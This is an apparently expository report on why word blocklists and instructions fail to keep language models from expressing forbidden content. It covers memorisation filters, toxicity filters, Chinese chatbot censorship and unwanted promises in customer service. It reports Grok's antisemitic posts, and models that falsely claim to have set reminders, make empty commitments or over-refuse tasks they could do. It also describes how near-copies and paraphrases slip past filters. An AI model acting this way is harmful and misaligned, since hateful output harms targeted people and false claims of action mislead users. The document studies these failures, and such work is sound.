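A weaker ban may suit fiction better. At *s* = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary stories but still allowed them when the prompt asked for them. That is sensible for a novelist who wants an essay on tapestries from a model that overuses the word "tapestry". It would work badly for the shop, because a customer who demands a refund makes the model more likely to write the banned word.

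A model can replace banned stock phrases with new ones. The project's software analyses the model's writing again after the first ban and adds any newly overused phrases to the list. According to its documentation, two rounds catch most of them. The experiments measured listed phrases, writing quality and variety of vocabulary, but not whether a replacement meant the same as the original phrase. In one test, regular expressions reduced matches for the "It's not X, it's Y" construction to zero, but a count of matches can't show whether the model drew the same contrast in another form.

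For the shop's one-word ban, this kind of backtracking is no better than masking. The sampler goes back to where it wrote "refund", leaves "We will" in place, and picks from the same three remaining verbs. At full strength, 3.5% of replies would still make a commitment.

### Asking the model not to use the word

Telling a model not to use a word is the easiest ban to write and the least reliable. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that a prompt only shifts the probabilities of tokens, while a mask removes continuations outright. In November 2025, Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that ChatGPT would finally obey users who told it not to use em dashes.

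Compliance now varies greatly between models. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), seven models followed an instruction to avoid given keywords between 75% and 99.9% of the time, and two exceeded 99%. Some failures are harmless because the model breaks the rule only while refusing the task or restating the rule. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) classified cases in which models used a letter the prompt had forbidden. In 443 of GPT-5.2's 493 failures, the model declined the task as infeasible, and its explanation contained the letter. Claude 4.7 Opus used the letter while restating the rule in 46 of its 146 failures. In the shop's case, the equivalent would be the reply "I'm not allowed to discuss refunds", which breaks the instruction without promising the customer anything.

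A model can also avoid the exact word that was banned but use another form of it. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) trained an English-to-Czech system to accept a list of banned words with each sentence. Only 9% of the banned words appeared in the translations as listed, but another 25% appeared with a different inflection. One banned word appeared because a quotation mark before it changed how the system split it into tokens. Training with stems instead of full words narrowed the gap between exact and inflected matches, but the share of banned words that appeared in some form rose from 34% to 39%.

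Why do instructions fail at all? Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 2,500 prompts that each had one natural one-word answer. One was "The capital of France is ___". Rana first calculated the probability *P*₀ that the model would give the natural answer without a ban. The next step was to add an instruction not to use that word and draw 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all. The fitted curve for the probability that an answer contains the banned word is

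1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76*P*₀)).

The fitted curve gives 5% when *P*₀ is 0, 17% when it is 0.5, and 45% when it is 1. The measured average rose from 5% of answers for prompts with *P*₀ below 0.2 to 44% for those with *P*₀ of at least 0.8. The slope is 2.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.53 to 3.01, so the trend is well established.

Single prompts vary widely around that trend. The curve accounts for 93% of the variation among the averages of five groups of prompts. For single answers, its pseudo-*R*² is only 0.165, where 0 would mean that *P*₀ doesn't help at all. A developer could use *P*₀ to guess which kinds of question will cause trouble, but not to predict the result for a single question.

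Naming the banned word can also make it more likely. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model used the word when picking the most probable token at every step, which happened in 624 cases. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes, or about 16% of all prompts. In another 40% of the failures, it lowered the probability noticeably, but not enough to keep the model from using the word.

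Backfiring was most common in failures where the word had been unlikely to begin with. For the 62 failures with *P*₀ below 0.2, the instruction raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. Part of that rise follows from how a failure is defined, since an unlikely word can hardly appear in the most probable answer unless something has made it more likely. Rana suggests describing the forbidden category, as in "Do not mention any cities", but has not tested this.

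Evidence from other models is mixed. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models and found that "do not mention" instructions generally made the banned word more probable, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as an exception. But it compared the word's probability shortly after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of other text, so the increase may reflect only the recent mention of the word. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) found no consistent sign that banning a concept makes it more prominent inside a model than asking for it does.

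More relevant to the shop, Ramnauth and Scassellati found that instructions kept the banned words out of the outputs, but these outputs were slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than outputs written without any instruction, by an average of 0.012 on their similarity measure. When told not to mention self-harm, the models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care.

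Rana's prompts also differ from the shop's situation in how many alternatives the banned word has. A model banned from writing "Paris" has few other one-word answers, so it either breaks the rule or gives a poor answer. The shop's assistant has plenty of synonyms for "refund", so it can more easily obey the ban and still make the promise.

### What survives a ban: the game of Taboo

In the board game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using several listed words, and the others try to guess it. Playing well therefore requires getting a meaning past a blocklist. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, July 2026) used 194 Italian cards to compare ways of banning words. It tested two fairly small open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, and ran the second both with and without a reasoning step before the answer. Descriptions could be up to 30 words long.

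The instruction forbade the listed words and any word with the same root. Masking blocked every token that overlapped with the beginning of a listed word's stem. Backtracking checked each finished word and returned to its first token if the word's stem was on the list. The researchers also tried *steering*, but only on Gemma. Steering shifts the model's internal activations away from the banned concepts. The table gives the share of descriptions that followed the game's rules.

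| | No ban | Instruction | Masking | Backtracking | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 55.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% | not tested |

Masking removed every listed word in all its forms. Its score is still below 100%, mainly because a description also failed if it contained the target word, which the researchers had not explicitly forbidden. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target word in 17.5% of its descriptions under masking, compared with 12.9% when nothing was banned and 3.1% under the instruction. Masking probably raised the rate because, as in the refund example, blocking the listed words leaves more probability for an unlisted one.

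The mask also blocked many harmless words. One card listed the exclamation "per la miseria", and because "per" and "la" are among the most common words in Italian, the software banned 2,171 tokens, compared with an average of 469 per card. Backtracking avoided this problem because it bans nothing in advance.

Eight people then tried to guess the target words from the models' descriptions. They succeeded 38% of the time under constrained generation (the study's term for masking and backtracking), 31% under steering, and 23% under the instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model blocked from the obvious words uses less obvious but more precise ones, while an instructed model writes cautiously and vaguely. If that is right, blocking the word "refund" could leave the shop with clearer promises than telling the model to avoid it.

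The evidence for this is thin, though. The percentages correspond to 24 correct guesses out of 63, 9 out of 29, and 15 out of 64. If constrained generation and the instruction worked equally well, a gap this large between them would still appear by chance about 7% of the time. Leaked target words, which are easy to guess because they appear in the description, may also account for up to half of the gap. Averaged over the models, leaks were about 8 percentage points more common under constrained generation.

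Automatic guessers gave mixed results. Both models guessed better from Gemma's constrained descriptions than from its instructed ones. But when gpt-oss-20b guessed from the descriptions it had written without reasoning, its ten most likely guesses included the target for 2.1% of the constrained descriptions and 3.6% of the instructed ones.

The models also described the targets poorly. People guessed the target from 85% of other people's carefully written descriptions and 95% of their spontaneous ones. Of the 160 model descriptions the researchers reviewed, 25 were nonsensical or unrelated to the target, including one that described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid. The study covers only Italian, and larger models would probably describe the cards better.

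Under constrained generation, about 6% of descriptions switched from Italian into another language, usually English, French or Spanish. Steering caused this in about 45% of descriptions.

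## How often do models reword forbidden content without being asked?

Researchers who study banned words impose a ban and then look at how models write around it. In ordinary use, the prompt might not mention a blocklist, and the user might not be trying to evade one. The model writes probable text, and some of that text expresses forbidden content in words that aren't on the list.

The most precise figures come from research on models copying their training text, because a program can compare each output with the original and count the copies that an exact match would miss. The evidence on abuse and politically forbidden content is less precise.

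### Copies with one change in ten tokens

Language models memorise parts of their training text and sometimes reproduce them, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. One remedy is to block any output that repeats the training text exactly. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built such a filter in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (2022) and tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public dataset of about 800 gigabytes.

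The filter is in effect a very long blocklist of the ten-token strings that occur at least ten times in the Pile. The software masks any token that would complete one of these strings.

Searching a full copy of the training data at every step would be far too slow, so the list is stored as a *Bloom filter*, a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a string, the software computes seven positions from it and sets the bits there to one. To check a string, it computes the string's seven positions and reads those bits. If any of them is zero, the string is certainly not on the list. If all seven are one, the string is probably on the list, although other strings may have set those bits.

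The filter never misses a listed string, but it wrongly matches about 1% of unlisted ones. An error rate of *e* requires −ln *e* / (ln 2)² bits per string, which is about 9.6 bits for 1%. The 1.6-gigabyte filter had room for about 1.3 billion strings.

Ippolito and colleagues then prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile, many of which occur there often, and let them write 50 more. The largest model exactly reproduced more than 12,000 passages without the filter and four with it. Those four were missing from the filter's list because they occur fewer than ten times in the Pile.

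But a near-copy needs few changes to pass. Changing one token breaks every ten-token string that contains it, so about five changes are enough for a 50-token copy, and most outputs needed fewer. When the mask blocked "Wildlife" and then "Game" in the name of a California government department, the model wrote "Wildife". In other outputs, "claim" became "claims", "Quarter" became "quarter", and "said" became "answered" after the mask had also blocked "replied". Masking "refund" had the same effect, shifting its probability to "reimburse" and "credit".

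To include near-copies, Ippolito and colleagues counted an output as a copy if its BLEU score against the original was above 0.75. BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and combines the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word strings that the output has in common with the original. In runs without the filter, they counted up to twice as many copies this way as with exact matching, so in the worst case exact matching caught about half of them.

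The researchers chose the threshold by looking at examples, and warn that it may count too many copies or too few. Besides removing exact copies, the filter lowered average similarity to the original to about 0.6 for models of every size. Many of the closest near-copies that remained were lists of numbers or other repetitive text, which matter less than a page of a novel.

The researchers also found near-copies in a commercial product, GitHub's code assistant Copilot, which had an option to suppress suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. When they gave it the unaltered beginnings of widely repeated texts, it sometimes continued them with changed capitals, small errors or different spacing, and the filter let these through. According to GitHub's documentation, the filter ignored spacing, but the researchers suspect that it didn't treat tabs as spaces. They give only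 a few examples, which aren't enough to estimate how often this happened.

The list also produced false alarms. Ippolito and colleagues found that 88.6% of human-written reference summaries of US bills contained at least one string that the filter would block. Some of these strings were chance matches, and others were names that any summary would need, such as "Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974". Matching shorter strings would catch more near-copies but also block more phrases like these.

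### Near-copies in larger models

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured near-copies in larger models with no filter. They gave each model 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and compared the model's next 50 tokens with the original. A near-copy could differ by up to five edits, counted in tokens instead of characters.

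Copies were counted in two ways. The first method counts a passage only if the model copies it when picking the most probable token at every step. The second counts a passage if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of copying it when sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The last column of the table gives the share of copies that an exact match misses, calculated from the other two columns.

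| Model and text | Copied exactly | Copied with up to five edits | Missed by exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia, most probable output | 0.61% of passages | 1.62% of passages | 62% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia, sampled outputs | 1.42% of passages | 2.57% of passages | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B, *The Great Gatsby*, sampled outputs | 164 passages | 240 passages | 32% |
| Llama 2 70B, *The Great Gatsby*, sampled outputs | 2,718 passages | 4,324 passages | 37% |

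These figures count passages, but a filter acts on outputs, and a model may reproduce the same passage exactly in some outputs and with slight changes in others. In Cooper and colleagues' example from *The Great Gatsby*, an older Llama model reproduced the passage exactly with a probability of 0.143 and within five edits with a probability of at least 0.716. A filter that looks for exact matches would therefore miss at least 80% of the copies of that passage. For the median *Gatsby* passage that Llama 2 7B could copy, it would miss about 72%.

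Of the 1,606 passages that appeared only in the looser count for Llama 2 70B, 1,289 had zero probability of being copied exactly, because at some step the original token wasn't among the 40 that the software allowed. In one case, the model had a 78% chance of writing "money— that" instead of "money—that".

A filter that ignored spaces and punctuation would catch that copy, as would many of the normalisation steps commercial blocklists already apply. Most of the edits were similarly minor changes to spelling, punctuation or syntax, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that some may come from different editions of the book. The missed shares in the table are therefore too high for a filter that normalises its text. But they also leave out real paraphrases, because five edits are too few to reword a 50-token passage.

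The controls in this study are good. On 5,000 Wikipedia passages that appeared after OLMo 2's training data was collected, the rate of apparent copying stayed close to zero even when matches could include five edits. These controls matter because near-matches can arise by chance or from a careless procedure. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that people now cite this research in lawsuits without always checking whether their own evidence meets its standards.

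### Toxic text without the listed words

Insults have no original text to compare against, as copied passages do, so researchers have to judge each output by its meaning. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) did this in *RealToxicityPrompts* with Perspective, an automatic scorer that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

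RealToxicityPrompts took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, continue each first half 25 times. It also tested several remedies, one of which blocked GPT-2 from generating words on a public list of profanities and slurs. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

| | No filter | Word filter | Further training on non-toxic text |
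|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 88% | 81% | 59% |
| Non-toxic prompts | 48% | 43% | 23% |
| No prompt | 33% | 27% | 9% |

A measure of the worst of 25 attempts can hide an improvement in the typical one. Suppose every continuation of a toxic prompt has the same chance *q* of being toxic. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is then 1 − (1 − *q*)^25, so a result of 88% implies a *q* of 8.1%. With the word filter, *q* falls to 6.4%. By this rough calculation, the filter removed about a fifth of toxic continuations after toxic prompts and about a seventh after non-toxic ones.

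The true reduction may be smaller still. Gehman and colleagues note that Perspective relies too much on swear words and can miss subtler abuse. If the filter turned an insult with a slur into one without, Perspective might well score the new version as harmless. The researchers' judgements agreed with Perspective's 80% of the time on 100 of GPT-2's outputs.

The experiment also can't show whether the filter did poorly because GPT-2 replaced listed words with other abuse or because most of its toxic continuations would never have contained a listed word. The difference hardly matters to a company that wants to know how much a list misses, but it matters for choosing a remedy, because redrawing would help only with replacements.

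### The same question five times

Asking a chatbot the same question several times shows how much a filter's result depends on the particular reply. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented in February 2026, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 politically sensitive questions to five chatbots (Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen). They wrote each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and sent each of the 240 resulting queries to every chatbot five times in March 2025, always in a new chat.

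The services could block a query before answering it, block it around a web search, or stop a reply after they had started sending it. The researchers could identify the last kind of block because the browser had already received some or all of the text. With DeepSeek and Qwen, these replies were on average almost as long as complete ones.

The services blocked at least one reply in 349 cases, which must count a query separately for each chatbot, since there were only 240 queries. The service blocked the reply on all five attempts in just 29 of these cases, or 8%. (The counts for the separate chatbots add up to 32, or 9%.) By contrast, when DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query itself, rather than the reply, the same chatbot blocked it every time.

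This contrast suggests that the filters behave consistently. A query is the same text on every attempt, while each reply is new, so the variation probably comes from the replies. Some questions produced the forbidden content more reliably than others. Kimi blocked 203 replies to 82 queries, an average of about 2.5 of the five replies to each query. If all 82 queries had carried the same risk, we would expect about two to have all five replies blocked, but eight did. At DeepSeek, one of the consistently blocked queries was "Who is the leader of China?", which is hard to answer without naming Xi Jinping.

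Varied wording probably explains some of the rest, but the replies also differed in content, and a reply that leaves out a forbidden fact isn't a paraphrase of one that includes it. Excluding queries blocked at the input stage, DeepSeek blocked 73.5% of replies after a completed web search and 11.7% when it skipped the search. The two groups may contain different questions, but a search also gives the model new facts and names to mention.

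Blocks at other stages also make the services look less consistent than they were. Kimi blocked 121 attempts after the search but before any reply. If it blocked a query at that stage once and blocked the reply on the other four attempts, the query would not count as consistently output-blocked, even though the user never received an answer.

Chinese standards recommend keyword libraries, but nobody outside these companies knows exactly how their output filters work. The results from Ablove and colleagues are good evidence that one blocked reply is a poor guide to whether the next reply to the same question will be blocked. But they didn't measure whether the replies that passed contained forbidden content, so their results don't show what share of it the filters missed.

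### An insult in ordinary words

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a series of antisemitic public replies to users on the social network X. In one, it picked out the surname Steinberg and added "Every damn time, as they say", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*.

Neo-Nazis have long used the phrase to harass Jewish people online, according to Wired's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025), although its words are harmless apart from a mild oath and people also use it for everyday complaints, such as late trains. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok replied that it referred to how often Jewish surnames turn up in "extreme anti-white activism", as quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*.

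In a letter to Musk (U.S. Senate, 2025), members of Congress from both parties wrote that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. They did not quote the trope, but based on the press reports, they very likely meant "every damn time".

This is an unusual failure for a blocklist because the wording barely varied. A single entry would have stopped most of those posts if someone had known to add it. But it would also have blocked every harmless complaint that used the phrase, since the insult depends on the surname beside it. The Blue Square Alliance, an advocacy group, points out that Grok also used "the noticing", which antisemites use for the claim that people are beginning to see a Jewish conspiracy. Blocking "noticing" would cause even more false alarms.

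Grok's hostility was partly prompted. A few days earlier, xAI had instructed it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Some users also goaded it, and Musk said it had been too compliant with their prompts. But the instruction did not mention the phrase, and a model trained on large amounts of unfiltered internet text can easily pick up coded language.

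In other posts the same day, Grok praised Hitler by name. A word list could easily catch that, but it would also block answers to history questions. xAI said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, but Axios quotes no description of the method.

### Does softer wording remove the meaning?

Many current models tend to tone down offensive language. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, does this without being told to. They collected 599 expressions from dictionaries, including racial, homophobic and misogynistic slurs, and found 23,347 sentences on the web that contained them. They asked the model to paraphrase each sentence three times, with no guidance on style. Only 232 of the 70,041 replies were direct refusals.

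Ten linguists, all native English speakers, labelled a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which were which. They used four classes, from mildest to strongest: formal or polite, informal, derogatory (language that insults or demeans people) and taboo (profanity and obscenity). A shift of −1 in the table means the paraphrases were one class milder on average.

| Class of the original | Paraphrases that kept the class | Average shift |
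|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.70 |

The model therefore softened most of the offensive sentences, even though a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. Newer models also produce less unrequested abuse. Ferrara and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 gave toxic output on 0.73% of the RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

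But a paraphrase in a lower class may have lost its contempt or only the slur. One original greeted someone with a homophobic slur and then asked a question about HIV. Two of the three paraphrases replaced the slur with "individual", and the third began "Hey there". The slur was the only insult in the original, so the paraphrases were no longer insulting. If a sentence calls a group stupid or criminal, however, a model could replace the slur with the group's ordinary name and keep the accusation.

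The linguists judged that 37.9% of the derogatory sentences were still derogatory after paraphrasing. How well a word list works on these depends on how many still contain a slur, which Ferrara and colleagues did not set out to measure. Suppose that 100 derogatory sentences each contain a listed slur, so the list catches them all. If 38 are still derogatory after paraphrasing and only 10 of those keep the slur, the list catches 10 out of 38, and its recall falls from 100% to 26%. There are 62 fewer violations, but 28 now pass the filter, up from zero.

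Softening removes a violation of a rule against profanity, because the rule is about the words, but with a rule against contempt, someone has to read the softened sentences and judge what they mean. Small models could not do this reliably in the same study. Six open models, given the four classes without training examples, agreed with the linguists on only 35% to 52% of sentences, and the best of six simpler classifiers trained on the linguists' labels reached 55%.

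## How do models word promises they should not make?

A promise is still a promise when it is worded politely, though an insult can lose its contempt that way. A shop that tells a customer "You'll have the £60 by Friday" is as firmly committed as one that says "I promise you a refund". Courts and regulators judge such statements mainly by what a customer could reasonably take them to mean. In recent tests, models readily made such statements in everyday words.

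### Liability without the word "promise"

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who "have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by completing "our Ticket Refund Application form". Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused to pay because it didn't accept claims after travel.

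In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on that statement. The airline could be liable whether or not its chatbot used a verb such as "promise".

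Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

The quoted answer contains neither "promise" nor "guarantee". The shop's list would have blocked it only because the form has "Refund" in its name, so it would also have blocked a correct answer that named the form. The mistake was in the words "or have already travelled", which nobody would put on a blocklist. This was one small claim, and another court might reason differently about a chatbot, but the shop would be unwise to count on that.

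### Rules against promissory claims

Financial regulators ban promises by their meaning. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, prohibits any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading" claim in its rule *2210. Communications with the Public*, but gives no list of promissory words. Firms must make sure that a statement isn't misleading in context. With a few exceptions, such as properly explained price targets in research reports, they also may not predict an investment's performance or imply that past performance will recur. "The fund has returned 8% every year since 2010, so you can plan around that" would break the rule without using any word that a list of promissory words would contain.

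The same rule sometimes requires the word that a blocklist would ban. A firm that illustrates how savings grow with and without deferred tax must state, where applicable, that the assumed rate of return "is not guaranteed". A filter that lists "guarantee" would block this disclosure.

These standards apply whether a person or a technology tool writes the text, as FINRA's guidance on generative AI, *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), states. They rest on general principles and are meant to cover new technology as it develops, according to *Communications with the Public*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report. A securities regulation published by the Washington State Legislature bans promissory claims in nearly the same words.

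### How soon models offer money

A model in a customer-service role may offer money before the customer has explained what went wrong. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, had models handle simulated complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery services. The simulated customers revealed their story gradually. The open model Qwen3-32B offered compensation in its first reply in 92% of conversations. GPT-4o mini did so in 62.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 30.8%, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro had made an offer by its second reply in 79%. On average, each model had received only 19% to 26% of the details when it first offered compensation.

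The models were allowed to offer compensation, so these offers broke no rule. But they suggest that a shop should expect promises early in a conversation, especially when the customer is angry, since Ng and colleagues found that aggressive customers could push models into conceding too easily. After further training on well-handled complaints, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, offered about half as much money on average and scored higher for how it treated the customer.

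### Promises that nothing can carry out

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures unwanted promises most directly. It defines a commitment as an action that one party owes another once some condition holds, within some period, unless the second party releases the first from the obligation. A commitment is *empty* if the action would take place after the current reply and nothing in the assistant's tools or software can carry it out. A chatbot that writes "I will remind you tomorrow" usually won't run again until the user sends another message, so there will be no reminder.

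A commitment can be empty because the assistant has no means of doing the thing ("I'll email you the summary"), because it won't be running at the right time ("I'll remind you tomorrow"), or because someone else would have to act and the assistant can't ask them to ("A colleague will call you back"). Tang and colleagues also count false claims that the assistant has already acted, such as "Reminder set for 9 am" when no reminder exists, and cases where the assistant could keep its promise by using one of its tools but never does.

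The test consisted of 293 requests for something to happen later, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They asked the assistant to set reminders, send alerts about events, arrange calls from staff or later deliveries, or remember something in future conversations. The researchers adapted 114 from commands to voice assistants and 26 from customer-support data, and made the other 153 by filling in templates.

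Each model answered every request in five setups. The first had no tools, and the second had basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator. The other three added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass cases to human staff. The researchers also varied whether the prompt stated what the assistant could do after its reply, and whether the assistant was general-purpose or handled support for an invented utility company.

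With no tools and nothing stated, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of their replies as a general assistant. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have acted in 8.7%. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4%. In most of its replies, it said it couldn't do what the user had asked or explained how the user could do it. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies in this study, including its own, but favouritism is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

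The 45.9% also depends on the mix of requests. Across the general and support assistants, the small models failed in 82% of replies to requests to remember something, but in 19% of replies to requests for alerts. On the 26 requests from customer-support data, which are closest to the shop's situation, they failed in 12% of replies.

The support assistant failed less often than the general one, in 30.6% of replies, but 27.3% of its commitments were promises that a colleague or the team would act, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. The shop would like its assistant to make the same kind of promise, "a colleague will look at your order today", which is empty unless the assistant can pass the order to a colleague.

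However, a commitment can be forbidden without being empty. If the shop's assistant says that the team will send the £60 and files a ticket requesting it, the study would count this as a success, but the shop would count it as a violation. When the support assistant could pass cases to staff, its failure rate fell from 30.6% to 16.7%, but the share of replies with a commitment barely changed, at 29.8% compared with 29.5%. Equipping an assistant better may therefore help it keep its promises without reducing how many it makes.

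The headline figures also leave out offers and promises that depend on the user's next message, such as "Once you send the file, I'll review it", because the assistant will be running when that message arrives. When the assistant had no tools, these made up about 47% of all the commitments the study detected. The shop would have to count them, since "Send us the kettle and we'll return your £60" promises a refund.

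### Ordinary words

None of the examples that Tang and colleagues gave their judge contain the word "promise" or "guarantee". The examples include "I'll remind you tomorrow", "A colleague will call you back", "Reminder set", "I'll keep an eye on it" and "we'll be in touch".

The harmless examples in the same instructions show why the wording that does occur would be hard to list. "If you enable notifications, the app will remind you" describes another program. "I will follow up next week" commits the assistant when it writes in its own name, but not in a cover letter it has drafted for the user. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is an empty promise unless the assistant has just set a reminder, and the text is identical either way.

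The study reports how often the models made these promises and in what forms. It did not test a blocklist on the models' replies, so it doesn't show what share of the promises any list would catch. Its examples illustrate the definition and aren't a random sample of the replies.

The closest thing to a test is a side study of chat logs. Tang and colleagues sampled about 49,000 replies that versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without tools gave in 2023 and 2024. To save effort, they fully checked only the replies with wording typical of promises or claims, such as "I'll", "let you know", "remind you" and "saved". They then checked a random 1,994 of the remaining replies to estimate how many empty commitments they had missed. They estimated that 14.43% of the replies with an empty commitment contained none of the listed wording, which would give the list a recall of about 86%.

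That recall is high, but the wording matches too many harmless replies for any shop to accept. It appeared in 13.1% of all replies, while only 0.17% contained an empty commitment or a false claim, so little more than one match in a hundred was correct. A support assistant that can't write "I'll" would also struggle to help anyone. The recall figure is uncertain too, because each hit among the 1,994 replies represents more than 20 replies that nobody checked. When people reviewed 49 of the detected commitments, they confirmed only seven. Most of the others were promises inside stories, e-mails and other text the user had asked for, or descriptions of what the model was about to do in the same reply.

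### How far to trust the checker

The checker first uses a language model to extract every commitment from a reply, without telling the model which tools the assistant had. Fixed rules then compare each commitment with those tools to determine whether the assistant could keep it. The language model also checks a few other things, such as whether the reply claims an action that never happened. The shop could keep the extraction stage and replace the rules with its own, which would check whether the assistant has the authority to make each commitment.

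Two people labelled 300 of the benchmark replies between them, including 100 that both labelled. They agreed almost perfectly, with a κ of 0.94 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). The checker's κ against their labels was 0.70. It caught 92% of the failures they found, but they judged 31% of the replies it flagged not to be failures. Subtracting all such false alarms, without adding missed failures, lowers the 45.9% to 31.5%, which is still high.

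The checker's most common error was to treat a refusal or a question as a promise. For example, "What time tomorrow would you like me to remind you?" suggests that a reminder is coming, but the assistant is waiting for an answer before it sets one. When a scheduler was available, the checker flagged 16.4% of the promises that needed a tool as made without using it. More than half of these were in replies that mainly asked the user for details, and excluding them lowers the rate to 7.6%.

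### Three fixes and their cost

Tang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the failures. The first and simplest adds a few facts to the prompt, such as "You cannot contact the user or anyone else." The second, which they call a *capability card*, adds instructions never to promise a later action that the assistant hasn't arranged with a tool, and to tell the user plainly when it can't help. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the same model rewrite any that fail.

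A model can avoid empty promises by refusing everything, so the study also measured *over-refusal*, the share of requests that the assistant could have carried out but declined. Without tools, the assistant could not carry out any of the requests, so it could not over-refuse. The table gives results for the four small models as a general assistant. The figures for the card and the rewriting are calculated from the reported changes.

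| | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Facts in the prompt | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Checking and rewriting | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

The facts also lowered the failure rate when the assistant had basic tools (from 32.8% to 19.5%), a memory (from 28.8% to 22.6%) or a way to pass cases to staff (from 23.7% to 15.4%), but they made almost no difference when it had a scheduler. Telling a model that it can't act between messages doesn't make it use its scheduler. The card removed most failures in the setup without tools, but with a scheduler it more than doubled needless refusals, as models declined to set reminders they could have set. Failures were hardest to remove in replies to requests to remember something. Without tools, the models still failed in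 28% of these replies with the card and in 14% after rewriting.

Rewriting looks best. It added few refusals in the setup with a scheduler, though over-refusal rose by 5 percentage points in the setup with a memory. But the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and then scored the results, so any promise it can't detect would remain in the reply and still count as a success. Rewriting also requires checking every reply, and it changed 29.2% of them. It never makes the assistant use a tool, so the user gets an honest answer but no reminder.

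All three fixes target promising itself rather than particular words. The shop could give its model a similar instruction, such as "never tell customers that we will pay them", but it would still have to check how well the model follows it.

### What counts as a commitment?

Even a system built to recognise commitments can differ from human labellers on what counts as one. Tang and colleagues compared their detector with DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations in which people had labelled the commissive utterances, those that commit the speaker to an action. The detector flagged about 45 of 300 utterances, and about 30 of those were among the 150 labelled commissive in DailyDialog (precision 0.67, recall 0.20). Its labels matched DailyDialog's on 55% of utterances, where chance alone would give 50%, so κ was only 0.10.

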